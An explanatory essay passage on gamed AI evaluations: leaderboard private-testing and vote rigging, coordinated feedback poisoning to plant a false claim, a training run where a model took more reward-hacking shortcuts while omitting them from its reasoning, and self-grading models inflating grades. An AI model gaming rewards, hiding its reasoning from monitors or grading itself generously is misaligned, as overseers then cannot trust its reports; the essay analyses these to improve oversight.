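AI companies have a large stake in public rankings of their models. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, became the best known. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from these votes.

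*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

This practice inflates scores even if every voter is honest. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions that each win half their contests in the long run. After 1,000 contests each, chance alone would typically give the best version a win rate of about 53 per cent. With three versions, it would be about 51 per cent. Singh and colleagues recommend a limit such as three private versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. The site could also remove this bias by scoring the chosen version only on new votes.

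A company's supporters could achieve the same inflation by casting false votes. A model that has won 500 of 1,000 contests needs only about 64 extra wins to raise its win rate to 53 per cent. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, because a dishonest voter has to recognise which model wrote each answer, but a distinctive style or catchphrase could reveal it. Taking the median vote would not help, since each contest has a single voter.

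Access to the votes gives companies another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received about 30 per cent. In an experiment, raising the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This gain reflects a real change in the model, which became better at producing answers that win on such prompts, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model does other work.

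Most of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. Their count of private versions is hard to dismiss on those grounds, but their judgment of what access is fair deserves more caution.

### Feedback buttons

Many assistants let users approve or reject an answer with a button. If the developer trains on these clicks, users can influence the training data in a way that paid raters can't, by choosing the prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that raters can't influence which prompts and answers they judge.

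Suppose ten people want an assistant to repeat a false claim about a small company. They repeatedly ask about the company, approve the answers that contain the claim and reject the others. They may be ten users out of a million, but if hardly anyone else asks about the company, they supply nearly all the feedback on it. The median of the feedback on that topic would therefore favour the false claim. It is safer to use the feedback to find questions worth checking, and then have independent raters or fact-checkers judge the answers before any training.

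### AI models that report on themselves

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. This makes the model a reporter on its own behaviour. If training penalises what the reasoning reveals, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or by leaving things out of the reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The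 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Shortcuts probably became more common, but anyone monitoring this model by counting words would have concluded that they had fallen by more than half. If the signs of shortcuts reflect their number fairly well, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in the words counted may therefore have come from shorter or vaguer mentions.

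In a comparable run, Google prevented the penalty from acting on the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, but weaker evidence about the rise in shortcuts, because the quoted passage gives no comparison for that. The effect could also be much larger or smaller in a larger model.

Training makes unpenalised reasoning more common, whatever produced it, so the model need not have intended to hide anything. As with the officials, the penalty discouraged admitting a shortcut but left the shortcut just as rewarding. A penalty based on an outside measurement, such as hidden tests that a shortcut would fail, creates an incentive to change the model's behaviour instead of its report.

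A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even without such a penalty. In its research on misbehaving models, Anthropic treats this reasoning cautiously and also looks at what alternatives a model had and how its behaviour changes in similar runs.

Developers also use AI models to grade answers, and a grader can have a stake in its grades. When training rewards high grades, a model that grades its own answers can increase its reward by grading generously, just as Gujarat's pollution auditors could keep their clients by reporting low emissions. The developer can remove this incentive by rewarding the grader for matching a sample of independently checked grades.

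A stake that is only described in a prompt may also affect a model's ratings. In the earlier experiment on occupations, an offer of payment changed GPT-5.6 Luna's labels. Testing for a similar effect in grading would require a model to grade the same answers with and without something to gain, because a grader may favour answers in its own style even when nothing is at stake.
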